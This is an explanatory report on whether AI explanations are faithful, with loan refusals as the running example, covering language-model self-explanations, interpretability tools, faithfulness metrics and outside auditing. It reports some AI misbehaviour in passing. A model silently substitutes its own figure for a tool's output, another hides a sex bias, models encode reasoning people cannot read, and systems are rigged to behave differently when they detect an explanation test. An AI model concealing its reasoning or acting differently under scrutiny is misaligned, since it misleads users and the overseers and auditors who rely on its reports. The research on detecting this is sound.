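Even when the answer depends on the text, a reader may not understand how. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in their reasoning that people cannot read. Tampering with the text can show that the model used the words, but not that it used them with their normal meaning.

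### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues ask whether a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions, which avoids the question of what happened inside the model. If the model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, a reader should be better able to guess its answer for a similar but younger patient.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The data came from seven datasets, which covered such things as heart disease, breast cancer, income and employees likely to quit. Five other language models tried to predict the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

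(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

Any sensible-sounding explanation might provide some of this benefit. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every model family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some private information about how they decide, and that Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that they have no such access is too strong. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the unrelated models'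 explanations scored 31.7%, which is nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

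That example, which suggests a concealed bias, was not typical. When the task was to predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they weigh the factors most relevant to the task. This is only partly reassuring for a lender, because those factors are the ones that belong on a refusal notice.

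This test suits lenders better than the others because it concerns decisions, which lenders can observe. However, the predictors were language models, not loan officers or applicants, and the decisions were simple choices between two options. Mayne and colleagues also warn that their score is an average, which may be inadequate where safety depends on the worst case. A lender can still apply the idea to a single refusal by changing the factor cited in the model's explanation and rerunning the application several times.

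### Is written reasoning an explanation at all?

Some researchers think a language model cannot be trusted to explain its own decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states this position in its title. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite an earlier version, circulated in 2025, when they warn that natural language creates a strong impression of transparency. They would treat a self-explanation as an argument for a person to assess on its merits. For instance, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis, then make the decision herself. The text can be useful in that role without describing how the model works. However, it cannot tell a patient or an applicant why a model decided as it did, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

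The usual reply is that reasoning can be informative without being a complete account. Young attributes a version of this to Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people detect misbehaviour even if it does not match the model's computation. The reply is most convincing when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. Someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in her head has to write out her working, and a reader can learn a good deal from it. Similarly, the model has to write down at least some of its intermediate results to reach the answer.

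But many of the decisions that people want explained don't require a model to write out its reasoning. A capable model can probably accept or reject a short loan application without writing anything down. The range of such tasks is also growing. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reported that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So although newer models did better on Young's hint test, the newest ones may be getting harder to check by reading what they write.

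### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to check a model's explanation against its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. One technique, the attribution graph, estimates which internal features contributed to a particular output. Another translates the activations into words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator of this kind developed at Anthropic. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reward was greater when the reconstruction was closer to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training did not directly reward descriptions for being true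 or even readable, so the researchers had to check separately whether they meant anything.

One of their cases shows how such a check can work. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. The translated activations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the tool and outweighed the feature for the tool's result. A bank would want to know if its model also replaced an affordability calculator's result with its own without saying so.

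The researchers also edited some of the translations and fed them back into the model. In one experiment, Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, the model switched to a different rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the translation had captured something that affected the output, but at that success rate the method is still crude.

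The translations are themselves explanations, and they can be unfaithful too. They often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, such as quotations that do not appear in it. Statements are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recur at several points. Researchers learned this by checking statements against the text, but they cannot check statements about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends confirming any finding by independent methods. It also reports a trial in which an automated investigator tried to identify a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translator and less than 3% without it.

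In the December statement, Lindsey calls this kind of translation tractable but says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it. The team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Few lenders could use these methods for now, since they require access to a model's activations.

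### Letting other software decide

A lender or public body can avoid part of the problem by making the decision with explicit rules and using a language model only to write the explanation. It can then compare the explanation with the true reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing.

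In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them. A small Google model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that their assets were too high but did not mention the home. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, the agency would have refused them again.

Arunkumar found that, among explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal with several, 37% would have left the person no way to succeed by changing only what the explanation cited. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was almost useless for detecting this problem, but a strong language model could detect it when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The best commercial models cited enough for a successful application in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Asking for every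 rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

Arunkumar recommends building the explanation from the decision rules, so that software works out which changes would succeed and the language model only puts them into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues see a similar role for language models in translating the output of technical explanation methods for non-experts. They warn that the model may still drop or invent reasons, and want a separate step to verify the wording before anyone relies on it.

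## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

When explicit rules decide who gets public housing, software can look up the true reasons for a refusal and check an explanation against them. For a complex model, there is usually no known true explanation to check against, so researchers have devised indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures often disagree about which of two explanations is better. Some of the disagreement arises because they test different claims about the model, and a lender can reduce it by deciding what its explanations should show about the model. The rest arises because the measures are unreliable, and the lender's decision can't fix that.

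### The missing answer key

To test whether an explanation of a lending model is faithful, we would compare it with a list of whatever influenced the model's output, even if those factors have nothing to do with why borrowers default. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, in 41 families. Researchers would probably not have developed so many if one were clearly right.

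One way to measure faithfulness is to check whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, for example whether LIME's simple stand-in makes the same predictions as the real model. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments in which Guidotti found that focusing on this agreement could mislead, because the explanations missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. This can easily happen when two features always move together, since a stand-in that uses only one of them can match every decision of a model that uses only the other.

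Another approach is to prove that an explanation method has desirable mathematical properties, such as completeness, but this is not enough either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a useless method that gives every pixel the same importance satisfies several of the proposed properties.

Most measures of faithfulness rely on experiments. The tester changes the input and checks whether the model's output responds as the explanation implies it should.

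### Three formulas and one applicant

Let s(x) be the model's score for case x, where a higher score means more support for the output being explained. For a refused loan applicant, this is her risk score. Let R be the set of features the explanation names.

Comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests whether the output depends on the named features. The tester removes them and measures how far the score falls:

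comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A bigger fall is better. Sufficiency, from the same researchers, tests whether the named features are enough to support the output by themselves. The tester keeps them and removes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Despite the name, a lower figure is better here, because it means that the named features account for more of the score.

The invented loan applicant from earlier has a risk score of 9.5. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. A short history and high credit use add 4, but only when both are present. "Removing" a factor means giving it the reference profile's value, which adds nothing to the score.

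| Reasons on the notice | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with them alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, credit use | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Missed payments, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, credit use | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

A notice that lists missed payments and credit use is the most faithful of the three by comprehensiveness but the least faithful by sufficiency. The best notice by sufficiency lists missed payments and inquiries. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because high credit use and a short history add 4 points only when they occur together. Removing high credit use therefore takes away all 4 points, but high credit use without a short history adds nothing.

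Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers in a feature attribution. The tester makes a random change I to the input, predicts the effect on the score from the attribution φ, and compares this with the actual effect:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by the change in its feature. A perfect set of attributions would have an infidelity of zero.

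Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the tester tries. For missed payments, inquiries, short history and credit use, the applicant's Shapley values are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, while LIME with very narrow weighting gives 3, 2.5, 4 and 4. If the tester corrects one factor at a time, LIME predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0, against 2 for the Shapley values. If the tester instead corrects a random selection of factors, each with a 50% chance of being included, the Shapley values still have an infidelity of 2, but LIME's rises to 4. This is because LIME predicts a fall of 8 when the tester corrects both history and credit use, and the real fall is 4.

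*XAI-Units* (2025) treats robustness separately from faithfulness. Robustness measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A lender that gave every applicant the same two reasons would have perfectly robust explanations, even if those reasons had nothing to do with its decisions.

### Deletion, retraining and random models

A deletion curve applies the idea behind comprehensiveness to a whole ranking. Software removes the features in order, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues summarised the curve as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

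AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [s(x) − s(x after k deletions)]

Here L is the number of deletions, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. An insertion curve instead starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the features in order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should rise quickly.

For the loan applicant, deleting factors in the order of their Shapley values takes the score from 9.5 to 6.5, then 4, 0 and 0. Deleting them in the order of the narrow LIME ranking takes it to 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0. Over all four deletions, the Shapley ranking has the better AOPC, 5.5 against 4.9. But a tester who stopped after one deletion would prefer the LIME ranking, because deleting its first factor, credit use, lowers the score by 4 points, while deleting the first Shapley factor, missed payments, lowers it by 3.

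The main weakness of deletion tests is that they make the model score inputs unlike anything in its training data. When a tester greys out a hundred pixels of a photograph, the score might fall because the model has lost useful information or because the picture now looks strange. The tester must also choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Tomsett and colleagues tried the average colour and random colours, and found that inconsistencies in how researchers calculate these measures can significantly affect the results.

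Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, made this choice more systematically for models that read scanned documents. They tried several replacements for each kind of input and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes the information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from how unusual the altered input is. This approach is sensible, but it only reduces the problem.

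In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution that takes more computation, called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The tester blanks out the pixels that the explanation method ranks as most important in every training image, then trains a new model on the altered images. The blanks are then no longer unlike the model's training data. If the method correctly identified the important pixels, the new model should be much less accurate than the old one.

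However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, not the one that needed explaining. Suppose a lender's model relies on credit use, and the tester removes it from the training data. If credit history contains almost the same information, the new model will use that instead and lose little accuracy, so a correct explanation of the old model will look wrong. ROAR also gives one result for a whole explanation method, so it cannot identify which applicants received bad explanations.

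Deletion and retraining can both give a method a high score for highlighting features unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues show that removing a suppressor variable, such as days since payday in the earlier example, always makes the model less accurate, so a method that ranks the variable highly looks faithful. As before, whether this is a fault depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or the world.

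In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues suggested a simpler check. The tester replaces the numbers that a model learned in training with random ones, then generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the model learned. The check was needed because some popular saliency maps looked reasonable for the wrong reason. Nauta and colleagues recount that Adebayo's team showed the maps could closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model.

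This check can expose a bad method, but passing it proves little. A method that produced new random numbers every time would pass easily.

### Building an answer key

Researchers can also create artificial data for which they know the right answer. For the FunnyBirds dataset, Hesse and colleagues drew cartoon birds from six parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, and the combination of parts determined the species. They tested how much the wings mattered to a model's classification by removing them and measuring the change in its output. The training data had included birds with missing parts, so removing the wings did not create an unfamiliar kind of image.

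Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and scored nine explanation methods on their similarity to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. On the silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On the time series, RISE, which hides random parts of the input, scored highest, at 0.52. A version of SHAP scored 0.007.

On the tabular data, which is closest to credit data, the plain gradient scored 0.98. The other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78, with LIME last. Each feature had about a hundred possible values, and the researchers defined its true importance as the change in the model's output when they lowered the feature by one step. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so this definition almost guaranteed it a high score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP compared each case with a baseline of zero, so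 they lost marks for correctly measuring something different.

An answer key therefore needs a definition of importance, and the choice of definition can determine which method scores best. If a tester graded explanations of the loan example by removing one factor at a time, the right answers would be 3, 2.5, 4 and 4, and the Shapley values would be wrong for two of the four factors. If the tester instead required the values to add up to the applicant's whole score, the narrow LIME values would fail, because they add up to 13.5.

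Artificial data are also simpler than real data. The researchers accept that their results should complement tests in real applications, not replace them. Haufe and colleagues agree that such benchmarks can only partly validate a method, but point out that a benchmark can refute one with a counterexample. If a method fails on an easy case with a suitable answer key, a lender has good reason not to trust it on a hard one.

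### Why the measures conflict

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these conflicts are not errors. They break each measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the case without the named features, and measures how far the model's score falls. AOPC also measures the fall in score but averages it over many altered inputs. Infidelity measures how far each response differs from a prediction based on the explanation.

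They rewrote eight measures in this form and found that the measures test three broad kinds of claim. Infidelity tests whether an attribution's numbers correctly predict changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and deletion curves test whether the output depends on the named features. Sufficiency and insertion curves test whether the named features are enough to support the output. A refusal notice that lists two reasons does not specify which of these claims the lender is making, so the choice of measure in effect determines which claim is tested.

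To prove that the conflicts are real, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes-or-no features and compared three explanations of the same output. Each measure picks a different winner:

| Attributions | Two main features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
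| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The model is not especially odd, since its score never falls when a feature switches from no to yes. There is also no random noise that a more careful experiment could remove. Shanklin and colleagues think that measures of faithfulness usually differ in the way that floor space and number of rooms do. If one house has more floor space and another has more rooms, a buyer has to decide which matters more, whereas if two thermometers disagree about the temperature of a room, at least one of them is wrong.

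The choice of what to put in place of a deleted feature might be part of an explanation's claim, or it might be a technical detail that adds error. When a lender chooses a reference profile for a refusal notice, that choice seems clearly part of the claim, because it determines whom the applicant is being compared with. Whether to replace a pixel with grey or with a random colour looks much more like a technical detail.

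### The bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues tested their approach on the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure, which fills a refusal notice with the factors that have the largest Shapley values. The researchers did not present this as a measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it is equivalent to one. For a notice N that lists k reasons, the measure is:

faithfulness = correlation between s(x) − s(x without D) and (number of N's reasons in D)/k

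D is a group of factors drawn at random using the weights from Shapley values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when D contains more of the notice's reasons. For the loan applicant, this correlation is 0.69 for the notice citing missed payments and inquiries, and 0.60 for the one citing missed payments and credit use.

The equivalence is exact, so the procedure always chooses the notice with the highest score on this measure. A bank could therefore truthfully report that its notices achieved the best possible faithfulness for every applicant. This would be no evidence that the notices were any good, because the bank would have scored them by the same standard the procedure used to choose them.

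The bank has to justify the standard in some other way. Shanklin and colleagues look for support in the notice's form, its governing rules and its purposes. All three support a reference profile close to the pass mark, which also helps the applicant see where she fell short.

How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. Splitting them avoids double counting, but this is not a good argument for the procedure, because the law does not define principal reasons as those with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. Notices need not state how much each factor contributed, so double counting would not necessarily mislead anyone. Listing credit use instead would better serve the aim of helping applicants correct mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to rank factors that interact, and they leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation rules for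 future work.

In 2023, FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. It found that some tools could reliably identify features related to refusals, but that no tool was best for every purpose. This suggests that lenders can benefit from choosing their tools carefully. But Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab judged the disclosed reasons by different criteria from those implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure. A lender should therefore check what a tool was tested for before relying on the result.

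### Testing the tests

Even a measure that tests the right claim might test it badly. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a distinction from psychology, where a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to and reliable if its results are consistent. They could not check validity without an answer key, so they checked reliability, because an unreliable measure cannot be valid.

They trained a model to recognise objects in small photographs, which it did with 86% accuracy, and explained its outputs with four methods. They also included an edge detector for comparison. They then scored all five with AOPC and with a measure of whether the most important pixels had the largest effects when changed one by one. If a measure is reliable, it should rank the five in a similar order from one photograph to the next. The researchers quantified this as:

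α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every photograph produces the same ranking, and an α of 0 means that the rankings are effectively random. Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could be statistically unreliable for individual explanations and that they measured different things. The unreliability matters to lenders because each applicant gets an individual explanation. A measure might show that one method is better on average and still be useless for finding the notices that are wrong.

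Later work mostly reached the same conclusion. Barr and colleagues (2023) documented further disagreement between measures, and Shanklin and colleagues cite their work as evidence that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which scores measures against conditions that a good measure should satisfy. Of the ten measures tested, an early deletion test called Pixel Flipping did best, though not perfectly. These conditions are themselves assumptions, and they differ from the ones Tomsett and colleagues used.

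Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to avoid such assumptions by using a model that people can read. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Because they could follow each tree's path to its answer, they could write what they considered a perfect explanation of every output. They then scored these explanations with four measures, including infidelity and a deletion test. The explanations scored as less than perfect on all four, and even the best measure was 30% away from the correct score. The researchers concluded that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

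The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because the perfect explanations also depended on a choice about how to weight pixels. Each one named the pixels that the tree had checked, which is uncontroversial, but weighted them by impurity, which reflects how well each check sorted the training images. The four measures test how much altering an image's pixels changes the output for that image. A check can sort the training images very well and still make little difference to a particular image if both branches lead to similar answers. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect a mismatch between two definitions of importance rather than a failure of measurement.

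The newest results are more favourable to some measures. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on four models and eight sets of documents, using 17 measures, nine of them for faithfulness. Five of the nine, including AOPC and sufficiency, ranked the methods very similarly. A sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others.

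Both outliers failed in simple ways. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the curve never moves in the wrong direction and 0 otherwise, so a little noise reduced most explanations to 0. Infidelity gave nearly every method almost the same score. Specifying a purpose would not have made either measure useful here, because neither could distinguish between most of the options.

The agreement between the other measures is good news, but they rank methods on whole datasets and might still disagree about a single document. They also all work by removing parts of the input and recording what happens to the output. Occlusion, the method that did best overall, does the same with one part of the document after another, and it even used the same replacements for hidden content as the measures did. The test therefore favoured occlusion, although it may well be the best method for these models.

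Measures of faithfulness agree less on language models' explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures to four models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions. On average, the measures gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from tossing two coins. The rate ranged from 36% for a small Mistral model to 54% for a large Llama model.

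### Too unreliable, or too vague?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the common recommendation to use several measures, treat none as authoritative, and report where they disagree. This is better than reporting one measure. Haufe and colleagues note that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a suitable measure, and a full report would make that harder. But a bank's validator who receives three conflicting numbers still has to decide what to do.

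Miró-Nicolau and colleagues advise against relying on any current faithfulness measure until researchers develop better ones. The evidence supports this advice for general-purpose scores, particularly for individual explanations of images and text. In those cases, the scores can depend on arbitrary technical choices, and the altered inputs used to test the explanations may be nothing like real ones.

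Shanklin and colleagues would tell her to decide first what the explanation should claim. This is better advice for credit decisions because it can turn a vague measure into a precise test. In the earlier example, the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. If the lender claims that correcting both listed problems would have led to approval, both of the competing notices are accurate. Her score would be 2.5 without missed payments and high credit use, and 4 without missed payments and inquiries. If the lender claims that the two listed problems were enough for a refusal by themselves, both notices are false, because her score would be 3 with only the first pair of problems and 5.5 with only the second. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two notices in opposite orders, but testing either of these claims about the decision gives the same result for both notices.

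Such a test takes as little compute as any other direct query to the model. It is also fairly reliable, because an applicant with fewer missed payments and lower credit use resembles people in the model's training data. The lender should write down the claim before running the test. Otherwise, it could pick whichever claim its notices satisfy.

Even with the use specified, a notice with room for two reasons must still list either inquiries or credit use, and both versions have passed the same test. More data would not help the lender choose, because it already knows the model's score for every combination of the four factors. The lender lacks a rule for deciding which reasons are the principal ones when factors interact, and that rule has to come from regulators or the courts.

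## Can an outside auditor detect false explanations?

An auditor who can test a firm's model on her own cases can often detect false explanations with little effort. If she sees only the decisions and explanations the firm has already issued, she may need an impractically large number of them. She cannot assume the firm's explanations are true, because it may have something to hide. For example, a lender whose model discriminates would prefer explanations that nobody can use against it, and it chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and what the auditor sees.

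Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish adversarial situations from cooperative ones, such as debugging, in which everyone wants the explanation to be right. They point out that people usually learn to trust someone's explanations by testing them over a long relationship. A refused loan applicant gets one explanation and may never deal with the lender again, so the lender has little to lose by misleading her.

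### Models that recognise a test

LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on invented people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a firm could exploit this by adding a detector that guesses whether a case is a real person or an invented one. The system applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to invented people, so LIME or SHAP describes the harmless rule. The software in the diesel emissions scandal worked in a similar way, recognising official tests and cutting pollution only while they lasted.

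The researchers built such models for 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The underlying decisions depended entirely on race or sex. The table gives the share of test cases in which the trick displaced race or sex as the most important feature, when the harmless rule used a single feature.

| Data | Real basis of decisions | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions left unchanged by the SHAP version |
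|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version designed for LIME left every decision unchanged. SHAP was harder to fool, and when the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the success rate fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness, which tends to spread credit over several features.

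The trick works only if the detector is reasonably accurate. Models built to fool LIME also did not fool SHAP, so an auditor has an advantage if the firm cannot predict which method it will use. These particular models would be easy to catch even without explanations, because counting decisions by race would expose a model that marks every black defendant as high risk and nobody else. A real firm's discrimination would probably be less obvious.

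Later researchers developed defences. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes inventing more realistic people, whom the detector would find harder to distinguish from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for signs of the detector instead. The auditor collects real cases and records the model's decision on each. She then checks whether the model treats invented people differently from the real people who most resemble them. If it does so unusually often, it is probably switching between two rules. On real data, this approach detected the manipulation and revealed the features it had concealed.

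Carmichael and Scheirer's defence needs only the model's final decisions, but the auditor must have realistic data that the firm did not supply. They tested it only against this one trick, and a firm that knew about the defence might find another. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists attacks on many kinds of explanation, so ruling out one form of manipulation does not rule out the others.

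### Summaries that look fairer than the model

A firm can also leave its model unchanged and publish a misleading summary of it. One common kind of global explanation is a surrogate, a short set of rules or a simple formula that reproduces most of the model's decisions. Many surrogates may fit a model almost equally well, and some look much fairer than the model.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote software to search for surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. One of their models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best surrogate agreed with the model in 91% of cases but had a gap of less than 6 points. Another model, which predicted reoffending, had a racial gap of 17 points. Its surrogate had a gap of 8 points but agreed with the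 model in only 75% of cases.

The software did even better on single decisions. The researchers picked out 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income, each in circumstances where it treated men and women differently. For every one of them, the software found a set of rules that gave the same prediction as the model but showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her. If each woman had complained separately, the firm could have sent her an explanation that looked fair.

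In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the model does not work well as a way to catch the firm. On four datasets, surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness still agreed with it in more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of cases. They did about as well on people whose data the researchers had not used to build them. One surrogate, tailored to a neural network, agreed with that network 95% of the time and with three other models between 93% and 95% of the time. An auditor who tested it on new people, or after the firm had updated its model, would probably notice nothing wrong.

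The follow-up suggests it is better to calculate how fair a surrogate could look while still matching the model closely. If such a surrogate could look much fairer than the model, the auditor should give little weight to the one the firm has chosen and would do better to measure the model's own decisions.

Even perfect agreement between an explanation and a model's decisions would not show that the explanation is true, because features correlated with race can stand in for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved this in *How do I fool you?* and tested how misleading explanations affect experts in law and criminal justice. Their bail model relied on race and gender. When experts saw an explanation that omitted both and cited previous time in jail and failures to appear in court, they were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than if they saw the model itself.

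### Picking a convenient truth

A firm may not need any of these tricks. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are so ambiguous that a firm can choose one that suits it without saying anything false. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the model and the people the method compares each applicant with.

Suppose the lender dealing with the loan applicant with four problems knows that its data on credit use are full of errors and would rather not deal with the complaints. It could adopt Shapley values, which would give her a notice that omits credit use but contains nothing untrue, and cite respectable research to support that choice.

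Counterfactual explanations give the firm even more choice. In the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The available counterfactuals also depend on the model. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while an equally accurate random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none. A lender worried about an embarrassing one-feature counterfactual could therefore look for a model without one.

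Even an auditor who read all the code could not call the firm's choice of explanation wrong, because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. They add that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

This is good advice for an auditor looking for discrimination, but it is less helpful to a regulator enforcing a duty to give reasons, who has to check the reasons themselves. The regulator can also reduce the ambiguity by deciding in advance what a notice must claim. The lender can then still choose between true notices, but it cannot defend a false one by appealing to a different definition.

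Explanations can also save an auditor work, at least in theory. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor checking whether a linear model uses a particular feature, such as postcode. A single counterfactual is enough if it describes the nearest case with a different outcome, because that case differs from the original only in features the model uses. Without explanations, the auditor might have to test hundreds of pairs of cases that differ only in postcode. However, this method works only if the firm tells the truth, which an auditor cannot assume when the firm is hostile.

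### Auditing from the outside

Suppose a consumer group asks thousands of loan applicants to send in their decisions and explanations, to find out whether the explanations were made up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. Their auditor has a random sample of people, with the model's decision on each and the explanation of that decision, but cannot ask the model about anyone else.

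They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions within a region around the case. For example, the region might be everyone who earns less than £20,000 and has missed at least two payments, and the rule might be that the model refuses them all.

To test this explanation, the auditor finds other people in her sample who fall within the region and checks whether the model refused them too. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule's decision differs from the model's. She sets a limit γ, perhaps 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if its error is at least that high. She wants to estimate what share of all the explanations are bad.

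The auditor needs to test the explanation on several people in the same region. Testing it on the applicant who received it doesn't help, because even an invented rule can fit the one case it was invented for. Testing one other person helps only a little. If the rule is wrong for 20% of the region, it still has an 80% chance of being right for the first person she finds. She might want 30 people before drawing a conclusion.

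The auditor's difficulty is finding enough people whom each explanation covers. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any of the explanations covers. A sample of n people will include nλ people from that region on average, so the auditor needs a sample of about 30/λ to find 30 of them. If the region contains 1% of the population, she needs 3,000 people. If it contains one person in a million, she needs 30 million.

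She might hope to get round this by combining weak evidence from many regions, each with only one or two people in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no such method can always work. They construct cases in which seeing too few people in a region gives the auditor no information at all about whether its explanation is good. For any method of auditing, there is some combination of model and explanations that gives her an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, if her sample is no larger than:

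n = c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

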